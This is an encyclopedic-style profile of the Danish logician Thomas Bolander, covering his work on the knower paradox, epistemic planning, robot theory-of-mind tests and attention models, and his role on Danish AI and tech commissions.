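# Thomas Bolander: Danish logician and public commentator on artificial intelligence

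## Who is Thomas Bolander, and what did he study before AI?

Thomas Bolander is a Danish logician and professor of logic and artificial intelligence at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). He works at DTU Compute, the university's department of applied mathematics and computer science, on what he calls social intelligence, a machine's ability to understand the people and robots around it and deal with them competently. He also often explains AI to the Danish public, with more than 100 public lectures and debates over five years, according to DTU. He has written a popular book on the future with AI, served on several commissions on AI, and received the H.C. Ørsted silver medal for science communication in 2019.

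His route into the field ran through an old puzzle in logic, the sentence that refers to itself.

### Education, posts and teaching

Bolander took his engineering degree at DTU in 1999. His master's thesis, which DTU lists as "Limitations in Formal Systems and Languages", already dealt with what formal reasoning cannot do. That September he started a doctorate on a DTU scholarship. Jørgen Fischer Nilsson and the mathematician Helge Elbrønd Jensen supervised him. He dated the thesis 15 September 2003, but DTU closed the project on 16 February 2004, so some sources date his PhD to 2003 and others to 2004.

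The steps after that are harder to date. An undated author note on the bookseller Alibris' page *Thomas Bolander* lists him as assistant professor of logic and computer science, and also names the two co-editors of a book he published in 2006. He was an associate professor by April 2014, according to Muehlhauser (2014), *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*. He became a professor in 2019 and now also heads the iMARS Lab, a DTU laboratory for intelligent multi-robot systems.

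DTU named him Teacher of the Year in 2006, and he won the same title at DTU Informatics in 2008, as Bolander notes in *Awards*. His courses have covered mathematics, computer science and AI. From 2011 he also helped develop and run the university's training for its own teachers at LearningLab DTU. He did this until 2014 according to DTU's profile of him, or until 2015 according to the list in DTU's *Appointments*. His publications on teaching include a 2015 chapter in Danish on developing courses through systematic evaluation. Outside the degree programmes, he teaches managers and specialists who need AI in their business, some of them through DTU's Executive MBA. From 2009 to 2013 he was director of studies at the Copenhagen University Extension.

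### What an agent knows

Bolander's doctorate was already about AI, which he approached through logic. In his thesis, *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003), he asked how an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, can reason about its own knowledge and beliefs without contradicting itself.

He started from a standard design in which an agent stores what it knows as sentences in a formal language and reasons by proving new sentences from them. For example, suppose a robot knows the positions of a black, a dotted and a white block. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on top of the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but to do that it must first recognize that it has no information about a striped block, which is a fact about its own knowledge. Bolander calls this kind of reasoning introspection. He thought agents would need it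 to learn deliberately, and also to cooperate, because Alice cannot predict Bob's plans without considering what Bob expects of her.

Epistemic logic is the formal study of statements like these. Logicians write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", where φ stands for any sentence. In the usual version, which goes back at least to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, K is an operator placed in front of a sentence, much like "not". Kφ is true if φ holds in every situation that the agent considers possible. Suppose the dotted block hides the white one from the robot. There is a white block on the floor in some of the situations the robot considers possible but not in others, so the robot does not know that the white block is there. It does know that the dotted block sits on the black one, because that holds in all of them. Operators can also be combined, so K¬Kφ means that the agent knows that it does not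 know φ. With a separate K for each agent, logicians can express what Alice knows about Bob's knowledge.

Bolander rejected this version in his thesis. It is often criticised for making agents logically omniscient, because an agent that knows a sentence automatically knows every logically equivalent sentence, however hard the equivalence is to spot. Bolander's main objection was that it could not express enough. An operator has to attach to a particular sentence, so in the ordinary systems it cannot express "some of my beliefs are false" or "Alice knows more about this than I do", which generalise over beliefs without listing them. Bolander therefore treated knowledge as a predicate, a property that the agent ascribes to a sentence by name. This lets the agent talk about everything it knows at once, but unfortunately it also lets the agent form sentences that refer to themselves.

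### The knower paradox

The classic paradox of self-reference is the liar, "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is not true, and not true if it is true. In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a similar paradox about knowledge, in which D is the sentence "the agent does not know D".

D is the sentence "The agent does not know D." If the agent knew D, D would be true, because nobody can know a falsehood. But then the agent would not know D, which is a contradiction. So the agent does not know D, and D is therefore true.

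So far the result is only odd. There is a truth that this agent can never know, although Bolander points out that a different agent can easily know it. He also notes the resemblance to Kurt Gödel's theorem that arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. The contradiction arises because a capable agent could also follow the short argument above and so prove D. If it knows whatever it proves, it knows D, but we have just shown that it doesn't.

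In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reached one could "prove" both that the striped block is on the floor and that it is not.

In his thesis, Bolander gives two answers to the objection that a robot has no need to think about D. The first is a standard result, the diagonalisation lemma. If a language can express basic arithmetic and name its own sentences, then for any property it can express, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. So the language contains a version of D whether or not the designer wants one. The second answer is more persuasive because it starts with something useful. An engineer would want a robot to be able to record that it knows nothing about the striped block, but that record is itself knowledge about the striped block. Using the ordinary definition of "about" and the rule that whatever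 the robot knows is true, Bolander derived a contradiction in eight lines.

Montague turned the paradox into a theorem in 1963. It concerns four principles, each of which looks harmless:

1. Whatever the agent knows is true: Kφ → φ.
2. The agent knows principle 1: K(Kφ → φ).
3. The agent knows the theorems of basic arithmetic, including those of pure logic.
4. The agent's knowledge is closed under simple inference: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).

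No consistent theory containing arithmetic can have all four principles for every sentence. Bolander's proof of this is shorter than Montague's and follows the informal story closely, but it needs a slightly stronger third principle. It uses a sentence D that is equivalent to ¬KD. KD implies D by principle 1, and D implies ¬KD, so KD implies its own negation, which proves ¬KD. Principles 2 to 4 then let the agent repeat this argument within its own knowledge, with a K in front of each line. The last line is KD, which contradicts ¬KD.

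Replacing knowledge with belief, which can be false, does not help much. Richmond Thomason proved a similar theorem for belief in 1980, and Bolander proved another that makes no assumption linking belief to truth. Under his theorem, an agent is still inconsistent if it believes arithmetic, draws simple inferences, never believes both a sentence and its negation, and can always tell whether it believes something.

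### What the thesis restricts

To deal with the contradiction, other logicians had dropped or rewritten some of the principles, or had moved to a weaker logic in which a contradiction does less harm. Bolander kept classical logic and the principles, but restricted which sentences the agent may apply the principles to. D remains in the language, but the agent can't apply "whatever I know is true", or any of the other principles, to it.

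The difficulty is deciding which sentences the principles should cover. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had shown in 1988 that the principles are safe for what they called regular sentences, in which K applies only to a specific sentence. Bolander objected that the operator version can already express all of these, so a designer who restricts the principles to regular sentences gains nothing by switching to a predicate.

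To get further, he represented sentences as points in a graph, with arrows from each sentence to the sentences it refers to, to its own parts and, if it is a general statement, to its instances. Self-reference appears as a loop. He proved that if no trail of arrows goes on for ever, as a trail round a loop does, one can give every sentence a truth value without conflict. By pruning arrows that make no difference to the truth values, he reached his main result, that the principles are consistent for all "protected" sentences. A protected sentence may generalise over what an agent knows, as long as the generalisation covers only regular sentences. D isn't protected, because the only sentence it is about is itself, and it isn't regular.

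The robot can now reason safely about knowing nothing about the striped block, if "nothing" means no plain statement of fact, such as where the block is. It can also reason about common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, as long as what they know is itself regular. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot can reason safely about "I have no contradictory beliefs". The robot has to use "I have no contradictory regular beliefs" instead, which Bolander thought would often be enough.

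The rule can't be loosened much, because the theorem fails if the generalisations may cover even the next larger class of sentences he defined. Vann McGee had shown in 1992 that no largest consistent collection of such principles can have a mechanically checkable list of axioms, so nobody is going to find a single best limit on what the rule allows.

Bolander's later writing helps show a drawback of this restriction. He noticed in the thesis that it sorts sentences into two levels, with the upper level allowed to generalise only about the lower. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008, substantially revised in 2024) reports that most logicians now find explicit hierarchies too heavy-handed, and repeats an example of Saul Kripke's. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon says about Watergate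 is false. Each statement covers the other, so neither can sit on a higher level, yet they create a paradox only if the two men's other statements about Watergate have a particular pattern of truth and falsity. Kripke used the example against Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages. Although Bolander does not draw the connection, the same objection seems to apply to protected sentences, because two agents who each generalise about everything the other knows would both fall outside the guarantee.

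### The 2006 volume

Bolander kept working on the paradoxes for a few more years. He and two philosophers then at Roskilde University, Vincent F. Hendricks and Stig Andur Pedersen, edited *Self-Reference*, a collection of eight new papers with an introductory chapter. Pedersen and two of the contributors, Graham Priest and Don Perlis, had already read and commented on Bolander's doctoral work.

*An introduction to Bolander, Hendricks, Pedersen (eds.): Self-Reference* (Bolander, 2006) describes the contributors' disagreement about how to resolve the paradoxes of self-reference. Priest accepts that some contradictions are true and changes the logic so that they don't imply every other statement. Perlis thinks that the liar sentence is neither true nor false, and that strictly speaking only agents, not formal sentences, refer to things.

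Stephen Yablo's paper bears most directly on the graphs in the thesis. Yablo had found a paradox with no loop, an endless list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue. If any sentence on the list is true, then the next one is untrue, so some still later sentence must be true, which contradicts the first. So they are all untrue. But then everything after the first sentence on the list is untrue, just as that sentence states, so it is true. Bolander therefore could not just ban loops and had to rule out endless trails altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether every paradoxical pattern of reference contains either a loop or something like Yablo's list.

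### What he took with him into AI

Bolander did not carry the technical solution into his later work. When Muehlhauser asked in 2014 whether the paradoxes mattered for people building AI, Bolander answered that in one sense they already had, since they had helped push researchers towards logics in which such sentences cannot arise. He had made the same move himself after his doctorate, adopting the simplest form of the operator version he had rejected. That form cannot generalise over beliefs, so he gave up the sentences his thesis had set out to save.

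He chose operator logics partly because they avoid the inconsistencies and often need less computation. He had also become interested in how actions and events change knowledge. Dynamic epistemic logic suited this interest because it adds rules for such changes to epistemic logic. It became the basis of his work on epistemic planning, in which machines take into account what others know when they plan.

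He also offered an argument from psychology. In an operator logic, knowledge comes in explicit layers: the first is knowledge about plain facts, the second is knowledge about first-layer knowledge, and so on. People seem to work in layers too. By his account, children master the second layer at around four and the third at seven or eight, and adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth. A machine with a similar limit would fail at some puzzles but could still manage fairly advanced social reasoning. This makes it plausible that an agent can do without self-reference, but hardly proves it, because people who nest their thoughts only a few layers deep may still generalise about their own beliefs. Bolander himself called the question much harder to answer, and expected self-reference to "always lurk in the background" when people choose a formalism.

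Bolander's motive did survive. He told Muehlhauser that one of his main reasons for studying introspection had been that agents need it to understand their own role among others, so that they can keep out of the way and help. The idea of a fixed depth also seems to have lasted. In 2025 he published "Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning" with Alessandro Burigana and Marco Montali, though the connection to his 2014 remarks is an inference from the paper's title.

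## How does his research try to make machines socially intelligent?

In a talk in Helsinki, Bolander (2016) quoted complaints from hospital staff who worked alongside a delivery robot called TUG. One described standing aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on", and another threatened to kick it in the camera if it announced its arrival during one more phone call. Bolander thinks that social intelligence requires a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to others.

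His research has concentrated on beliefs. He aims to give a machine an explicit logical model of what everyone around it believes, including what they believe about each other, and to let the machine plan with that model.

### Planning with knowledge

Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes a sequence of actions leading from a starting point to a goal. Bolander (2017) illustrates it in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* with a father who must fetch his daughter's birthday present from the post office and wrap it. A classical planner needs a list of the facts that hold at the start and, for each action, a precondition and an effect. The precondition for wrapping the present, for example, is that the father has it. But suppose there are two post offices and he doesn't know which one has the parcel, or that his daughter mustn't see him carrying it. A good plan then depends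 on what people know, and in the second case the goal includes keeping the daughter from finding out about the present.

In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (2011), Bolander and Andersen set out a general framework for such problems. A planning task consists of a starting state of knowledge, a set of available actions, and a goal. The state is a set of possible worlds, with links between worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. The goal is a formula of epistemic logic, so it can concern what agents know about each other.

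The actions come from dynamic epistemic logic, which Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced in 1998. An action looks much like a state, but it contains possible events instead of possible worlds. Each event has a precondition and may change some facts, and links join the events that an agent cannot tell apart. To work out what everyone knows after an action, one computes the product update:

- The new worlds are all pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of event e holds in world w.
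- An agent confuses (w, e) with (v, f) only if it confuses w with v and also e with f.
- The facts in (w, e) are those of w, except where e changes them.

Suppose an agent faces a closed box that may be full or empty. It starts with two possible worlds it cannot tell apart. Opening the box can lead to two events that it can tell apart, finding the box full or finding it empty. Pairing each world with each event gives four combinations, but only two are possible, because what the agent finds must match what is in the box. The agent can tell these two apart, so it will know what is in the box once it has opened it. It doesn't know in advance what it will find, but it can still plan to open the box and then empty it, since that plan works either way.

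A plan solves the task if the goal holds after all the updates, which Bolander and Andersen write as s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ ⊨ φ.

### Did he create the field?

According to DTU, Bolander "has created a new branch of research in AI, epistemic planning". Bolander and Andersen, however, acknowledged that Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel had independently begun to use dynamic epistemic logic for planning, in a technical report of May 2010. That report covered only actions that change what agents know, whereas Bolander and Andersen's 2011 paper also covered actions that change the facts. They also cited two papers from 2002, one by van der Hoek and Wooldridge on planning for goals about knowledge and one by Petrick and Bacchus on planning with incomplete information.

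In *PhD position on epistemic planning in Copenhagen, Denmark (DTU)*, Bolander (2024) claimed only to have initiated the line of research based on dynamic epistemic logic. Even this is a little generous, given the 2010 report, and it seems fairest to call him a co-founder. That line of research has become influential. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) calls dynamic epistemic logic a "quasi standard" for such problems because it can express so much, and cites the 2011 paper.

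### The Sally-Anne test

Psychologists often test a child's theory of mind with a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, but children under four tend to say the box.

Bolander and Andersen's first version of this story did not quite capture Sally's false belief. In it, Sally cannot tell whether Anne moved the marble, so she becomes unsure where it is, when she should be confidently wrong. The 2011 framework models knowledge, which means that an agent always considers the real world possible and so cannot hold a false belief.

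Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, a 2014 paper, formalised the test properly. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, use a simplified version of his method. The links are now one-way arrows, which lead from a world to the worlds the agent believes it may be in. The model also records who can see whom. The story then runs as follows:

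1. Sally and Anne see each other. There is one world, and both believe they are in it.
2. Sally puts the marble in the basket. Anne sees this, so there is still only one world.
3. Sally leaves. "Sally sees Anne" and "Anne sees Sally" both become false.
4. Anne moves the marble to the box. The update makes two copies of the model, one with the move and one without it. Anne's arrow stays in the copy with the move. Sally's arrow leads from there to the copy without it.

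Sally believes whatever is true in the copy that her arrow points to from the real world. The marble is in the basket there, because the update did not change that copy. Anne also believes in that copy that the marble is in the basket, so the model correctly predicts that Sally thinks Anne believes it is there.

The same method handles beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Sally secretly watches the move through a window. Sally knows where the marble is, but Anne wrongly thinks that Sally still believes it is in the basket. Psychologists call Anne's mistake a second-order false belief.

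### The Pepper robot

Dissing and Bolander put the system on Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes, and were free to move the cubes or leave the room. Two depth cameras on tripods watched the people and the table. Neural networks recognised faces and body poses, while printed markers identified the cubes and boxes. The software turned the camera data into logical actions and updated the model after each one. Anyone could then ask aloud where a person believed a cube was.

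Fifty people who did not know the robot took part in 25 runs of the Sally-Anne test, and the robot correctly identified their false beliefs every time. In most of the runs, though, a participant had to repeat at least one action because the cameras had missed it, usually when a cube moved too fast and blurred. So the perfect score is good evidence that the logic works when the input is right, but not that the whole system would work in a busy office.

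The researchers also devised a new second-order test on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot. A red cube starts in box 1, with A, B and C present. A leaves. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back, and then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both rightly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot passed without having been programmed for this particular story. As far as Dissing and Bolander knew, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief test before.

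They also tried a more practical use. When someone told the robot they had come for a certain cube, it told them where the cube was unless they already believed it was there. It did something similar when a person reached for a box that no longer held what they expected. An employee would presumably prefer this to a robot that announces everything it knows.

The robot could follow only a few kinds of action, and it assumed that its own beliefs were always true. It also couldn't model a person correcting a false belief. If Sally's only arrow leads to a world with the marble in the basket, telling her that it is in the box removes that world and leaves her with none. By the usual definition, she would then believe everything. To fix this, Dissing and Bolander suggested plausibility models, which also rank worlds by how likely an agent finds them. Bolander and Hermine Grosinger of Örebro University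 have since used such models in a paper, due to appear in 2026, on robots that offer help unprompted.

The robot tracked beliefs but did not search for plans. The researchers proposed adding epistemic planning next, using a method Bolander had developed with Thorsten Engesser, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel for coordinating without explicit agreement.

### Why no planner can always succeed

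Bolander and Andersen proved that when planning tasks involve several agents, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

With one agent the problem is decidable, because a search can go through the finitely many states that differ in any way that matters. With several agents, there is no limit to the layers of knowledge they can have about each other's knowledge. In one of Bolander and Andersen's examples, three logicians share a car, and one of them remembers that he left the lights on, so the battery is flat. He can tell the second logician, tell the third, or go and turn off the lights, and his colleagues cannot always tell which of these he has done. Suppose he tells the second and then the third. The third can work out that the lights were never turned off, and that the earlier action must have been telling the second. So the third now knows that the second knows about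 the battery. Each further round adds another layer of knowledge, so the states keep growing.

The proof uses this growth to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each used cell on the machine's tape becomes a possible world. The worlds form a chain whose links alternate between two agents, which makes the order of the cells clear. Each step the machine can take has a matching action that rewrites the chain in the same way. The goal is to make a symbol meaning "halted" true somewhere in the chain. A plan therefore exists if and only if the machine eventually halts, and no program can decide whether that will happen for every machine.

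A planner can still try all sequences of actions, shortest first. It will find a plan if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever. Bolander and Andersen didn't think this ruled out the approach, since a real robot would stop searching after a while anyway.

Another response is to restrict the actions. With Guillaume Aucher, Bolander showed that banning actions that change facts is not enough to make the problem decidable. A summary table in Bolander's 2015 talk *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* shows that the problem becomes decidable if preconditions concern only plain facts and not what anyone knows. Bolander continued this work with three researchers in Rennes in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020). Others are still working on the problem, and *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) gives another proof.

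### Limiting the depth

In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024), Bolander, Burigana and Montali restrict the planner instead of the actions. A plain fact has depth 0, "Anne knows the marble is in the box" has depth 1, and "Sally knows that Anne knows it" has depth 2. Their planner ignores everything deeper than a bound b. They justify the bound by the amount of computation planning requires, not by the psychology Bolander had cited in 2014.

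After each action, the planner replaces the state with the smallest one that agrees with it on every statement up to depth b. States that agree to that depth become identical, so the planner can easily spot one it has already visited. Checking a precondition about someone's knowledge uses up some of the depth, so once a simplified state is only an approximation, the planner subtracts the depth of each action from its bound. It abandons a branch when too little depth remains to check the goal. If it finds no plan, it raises b by one and tries again.

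The researchers proved that any plan the algorithm finds is a real solution. They also proved that it will find a plan of at most u actions, if one exists, when the bound is at least cu + o, where c is the greatest depth in the actions' preconditions and effects, and o is the depth of the goal. If no plan exists, the version that keeps raising the bound can still run forever, as expected from the undecidability result.

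For a fixed bound b, a version that records visited states always stops, but the guarantee on its running time is weak. The limit grows exponentially in the number of agents and facts when b is 0, doubly exponentially when b is 1, and so on. With ten agents and facts in total, exponential growth gives 2¹⁰, about a thousand, while doubly exponential growth gives 2 to the power of 2¹⁰, which has more than 300 digits. Most tasks should take far less time than the worst case, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

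In tests on standard problems, the planner consistently beat an ordinary search. The researchers had implemented only the version that doesn't remember visited states. The two programs usually examined a similar number of states, so the gain seems to have come from making the states smaller. The gain was largest on a problem the researchers designed to show the method's strengths, in which an agent must turn on several switches, each under a different supervisor. With eight switches, the new planner took 16 seconds and the ordinary one took 5 minutes. With nine, the new planner took 3 minutes, and the ordinary one had not finished after 30. The goal was only to turn the switches on, so the planner could ignore who knew what. Even so, the ninth switch made it about eleven times slower.

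### Attention

A depth limit is a crude way to simplify, because it discards deeply nested knowledge whether or not it is relevant. Bolander is looking for a more selective way in his current project, Attention in Epistemic Planning, which he leads from 2025 to 2029 with funding from the Danish Council for Independent Research. DTU Compute's *DFF Research Project 2025-2029* gives the example of a robot that is fetching coffee for a patient and can ignore what one doctor knows about another doctor's view of the patient's beliefs. The project also aims to help robots reason about people, whose attention is limited too.

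In Bolander's first model of attention, published with colleagues in 2016, agents noticed either everything or nothing. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic models of (in)attentive agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) let agents attend to some facts and not others. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) let them attend to any statement, including statements about what other agents believe or attend to.

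They use the example of Ann, who is reading a job applicant's CV. She attends only to the publications and misses the applicant's contributions to diversity, but believes she takes in everything. An AI agent that checks for bias can represent both what she misses and her belief that she misses nothing. In the 2025 version, it could also represent her listening to one candidate on a topic and ignoring another. The example is worked out in logic, and the researchers did not test such an agent on real hiring decisions.

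The paper also makes the models much smaller. Previously, an action needed a separate event for each combination of who noticed what. By the 2023 definition, revealing two facts to two agents takes 25 events, and revealing them to ten agents takes more than a million. The new version needs four in both cases, one for each set of facts that someone might notice. It encodes the remaining information in conditions on the arrows, such as "follow this arrow if you attend to the first fact but not the second". The researchers proved that such models can express exactly what the standard ones can.

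It will be harder to find out whether attention makes planning faster in practice. The project plans to implement it on humanoid robots and check how well the models match people's limited attention.

### Students and other collaborators

Several of Bolander's co-authors began as his doctoral students. Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen, who wrote the 2011 paper with him, completed the thesis *Towards Theory-of-Mind agents using Automated Planning and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2014). From 2010 to 2014, Martin Holm Jensen worked on epistemic planning for several agents. Alessandro Burigana, a co-author of the depth-bounded planner, studied in Bolzano with Marco Montali as principal supervisor. Ludovico Deponte joined the attention project in 2025 and wrote a 2026 workshop paper on modelling simultaneous actions. Gaia Belardinelli is the project's postdoc.

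DTU Compute's *Student project supervision* lists five more doctoral students whom Bolander helped supervise. He was the main supervisor of Andrés Occhipinti Liberman, with Nina Gierasimczuk as co-supervisor. He had a secondary role in supervising Anders Schlichtkrull, Hanna van Lee, Andrea Dittadi and Lluis Romul Sala Vilar. Schlichtkrull used proof assistants to check algorithms and systems of logic.

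DTU Compute also lists Bolander as a scientific participant in a project outside epistemic planning. The project, which runs from 2023 to 2026, is about contestable AI (AI whose decisions people can challenge) in health care, law and finance.

### Hand-built models and language models

Researchers can also try to give a machine a theory of mind by training a model on data. Dissing and Bolander called this a "very interesting alternative" in 2020, but argued that their own approach had a crucial advantage. If their robot perceives every action correctly and the story uses only actions it supports, it will provably pass any false-belief test, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A trained model's good score on a set of test questions doesn't guarantee that it will pass others.

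However, the guarantee holds only once someone has specified the possible actions and the cameras have recognised them. A language model can process a story about a grudge or a hint as easily as one about a marble, in ordinary words and without anyone listing the possible events first. It may misunderstand the story, but Pepper could not have represented most such stories at all. In 2023, researchers found that language models struggled to spot when a character had made a faux pas, though those models are too old for the result to be much evidence about current ones.

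Explicit models of knowledge may also be useful for testing other AI systems. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark that tests theory of mind in agents that must act in a setting with rooms and objects. In one task, a bowl must end up on a table and one agent must know that the other knows it is there. The agents can exchange at most two messages. The benchmark's software turns "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows" into an ordinary fact that a message can make true, so a classical planner can check whether the task is possible. This method is much simpler than Bolander's possible worlds, and it works because the designers choose in advance which beliefs matter.

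*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by Davila and colleagues that combines reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic with language models to plan conversations around what the user believes.

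## How did he become a public voice on AI in Denmark?

From 2009 to 2013, when he began working on epistemic planning, Bolander was head of studies at the Copenhagen University Extension, which offers evening classes and lectures to the general public. He now lectures often himself. By 2020 he was helping to organise Science and Cocktails, a series of science talks with drinks and music.

DTU lists appearances there, at the Heartland and BLOOM festivals, and at Folkemødet, an annual gathering on the island of Bornholm where politicians, organisations and the public debate. Around 2022, DTU counted over 100 lectures and debates, or about one every two and a half weeks. He also wrote a chapter drawing on recent AI research for an upper-secondary mathematics textbook, and has been active in the Mathematics Center, which gives pupils free homework help.

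He seems to write for the public less often. In *Humanoide robotter*, Bolander (2026) assessed the state of humanoid robots for the science news site Videnskab.dk, but the site's list of his latest articles shows none between February 2021 and September 2025. He has also made podcasts and videos for Forskerzonen, the part of the site where researchers present their own work.

In one of his lecture demonstrations, Bolander plays two pieces of music, one by a Baroque composer and one by a machine that has learned some of the rules of Baroque music. The audience votes on which is real. According to DTU, many people guess wrong, and afterwards begin to understand what a robot can and cannot do. The choice of period probably helps the machine, because Baroque composers followed fairly strict rules about harmony and about how separate melodies may move together. A program can get far enough by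 learning these rules to fool a lay audience, though that is much easier than inventing the style.

### Prizes

In 2018 Bolander came third in Forskerzonen's prize for the best science communication of the year. In 2019 the Society for the Dissemination of Natural Science awarded him the H.C. Ørsted Silver Medal. According to DIS, a study-abroad programme in Copenhagen where Bolander also taught, the medal rewards outstanding popular science writing over several years. DIS also reported that he won it for his research, but DTU and Bolander both say it was for science communication.

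Bertel Haarder, a former education minister, presented the medal that September. Bolander then gave a lecture on socially intelligent robots and asked the audience when AI would reach human level. They said in 30 years, the same answer people gave in the 1960s.

His most recent honour is the 2024 DAIR Lifetime Achievement in AI award. Bolander lists it without saying which organisation gave it or for what work.

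### Commissions and the expert group

Bolander has sat on several technology advisory bodies, including the Danish Chamber of Commerce's Tiger Council and a digital think tank run by the managers' organisation Lederne. His three best-documented roles are on the SIRI Commission, the TechDK Commission and the government's expert group on tech giants.

In 2016, Ida Auken, a member of parliament, and Thomas Damkjær Petersen, the chair of the engineers' union IDA, started the SIRI Commission, which was not a government body despite its name. In the commission's *Hvad skal vi med AI?* ("What should we do with AI?", 2020), they recall that the press was full of frightening stories about mass unemployment, while politicians showed little interest in discussing the technology as a whole. The commission set out to study how AI would affect jobs and society, how Denmark could profit from it, and how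 to involve more people in the debate. Its members included researchers, union leaders and managers from companies such as IBM and Microsoft.

Bolander was still a member of the commission in June 2020, since he is not among those marked in the printed membership list as having left early. The list does not include joining dates. By June 2020 the commission had published six films and ten reports, on subjects from transport and health to financial technology and the media. Bolander explains what AI is in one of the films.

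Djøf, a trade union for lawyers, economists and other social scientists, set up the TechDK Commission and provided its staff. The members worked independently and without pay. Bolander is listed as a member in the commission's second report, from November 2019, and on the final membership list, from August 2022. So is Vincent Hendricks, with whom he had edited *Self-Reference*.

The TechDK Commission published reports on the economy, democracy and culture, and shorter analyses of public administration and health. Its closing statement, *Efterskrift*, describes earlier proposals for a tax on large technology companies' Danish turnover and for clinical tests of health technology before doctors use it. Its report on democracy also proposed prison sentences for gross breaches of data protection law. The commission did not expect every member to agree with every proposal, so Bolander's membership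 does not show that he supported any particular one.

In the democracy report, the commission cites Bolander for the idea that the more intelligent, flexible and easy to train people want a system to be, the less they can control it or guarantee that it will act as intended. The commission contrasts programs whose rules people write, and can therefore correct, with programs that learn from examples and cannot explain their answers. Bolander's own planners use rules that people write.

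The government set up the expert group on tech giants, and the business minister personally appointed its members, initially for two years. The group began in June 2022 with Mikkel Flyverbom, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, as chair. Four of the eleven people on its printed list had come from the TechDK Commission: Bolander, Flyverbom, Mie Oehlenschläger and Rikke Frank Jørgensen. The group's task was to advise on how companies whose business depends on collecting user data affect Danish society, and on how to strengthen democratic control over them.

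The group's first report, *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023), made 13 recommendations, including effective age checks, a ban on profiling people from their personal data, and turning off features such as autoplay by default. The government decided to follow all 13, according to *Ekspertgruppens AI-anbefalinger* (2024), a fact sheet on the group's next set of proposals. The group thought that Denmark could not carry out the vast majority of the 13 alone because they had to go through the EU.

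The next 13 recommendations, from February 2024, concerned AI. The group wanted tech giants to label AI-generated content on their platforms, leave chatbots switched off by default, and document that they respect copyright. Its third report, *Tech-giganternes rolle som digital infrastruktur* (2024), proposed seven principles for reducing Denmark's dependence on these companies. One was that nobody should have to use their services to get information or take part in social, cultural and democratic life. CBS reported that three ministers attended the launch in December 2024. Bolander was still listed as a member, so he had served beyond the first two years.

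These recommendations are also the group's rather than Bolander's own. In 2023, however, the group reported "total agreement", presumably including his, that regulation and enforcement had to move much faster.

### The chapter he signed alone

Bolander alone is credited with the chapter on research and education in the SIRI Commission's June 2020 report. The argument is his own and leads up to the proposals at the end, which are made in the commission's name.

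He starts from the familiar point that new technology changes the skills people need, as driving a combine harvester takes different skills from swinging a scythe. Unlike the harvester, AI is not confined to one problem. Researchers are trying to reproduce parts of human thinking in general, such as learning, planning and perception, so AI can affect a lawyer's work as well as a forklift driver's.

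To show how fast technology had moved, he wrote that the world's digital storage had grown about a billionfold in 25 years, from 75 terabytes to 75 zettabytes. The first figure must be far too low, so the growth, though enormous, was far less than a billionfold. Seventy-five terabytes would fill only about 150,000 hard disks of 500 megabytes, and manufacturers sold tens of millions of personal computers in 1995 alone.

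Bolander thought that machines could in theory take over any human ability to solve problems by thinking, but that they were nowhere near this and might never get there. He repeated the point from his medal lecture that since about 1950, people had kept predicting human-level AI in roughly 30 years. He concluded that nobody could say exactly which skills Denmark would need, and that workers at every level would have to keep retraining. The failed predictions support this conclusion, but they are no reason to expect human-level AI to come late rather than early.

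He then divides the skills Denmark needs into four groups.

Bolander rejected the common fear that Europe was falling behind in AI research. Europe had historically published more journal articles on AI than either the United States or China. China overtook it only in 2018. Europe still produced 27 per cent of the world's total that year, and other researchers cited its articles more often than China's. He warned that this lead could disappear quickly, because the annual number of articles had doubled between 2014 and 2018.

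But journal articles are a narrow measure. In the next chapter of the same report, Anders Hvid, co-founder of the company Dare Disrupt, wrote that Europe invested much less than the United States and Asia and was far behind in building companies and products.

Bolander wanted Denmark to specialise in AI that suited its values. He cited the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures, in which Denmark stands out from both the United States and China for its emphasis on community, equality, quality of life and cooperation. He recommended research on AI for health care and on AI with good social skills, carried out together with psychologists, philosophers and sociologists. This was also an argument for funding his own field. He also called for research on bias and on explaining AI decisions, because he thought existing methods could not solve these problems reliably, however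 carefully companies used them.

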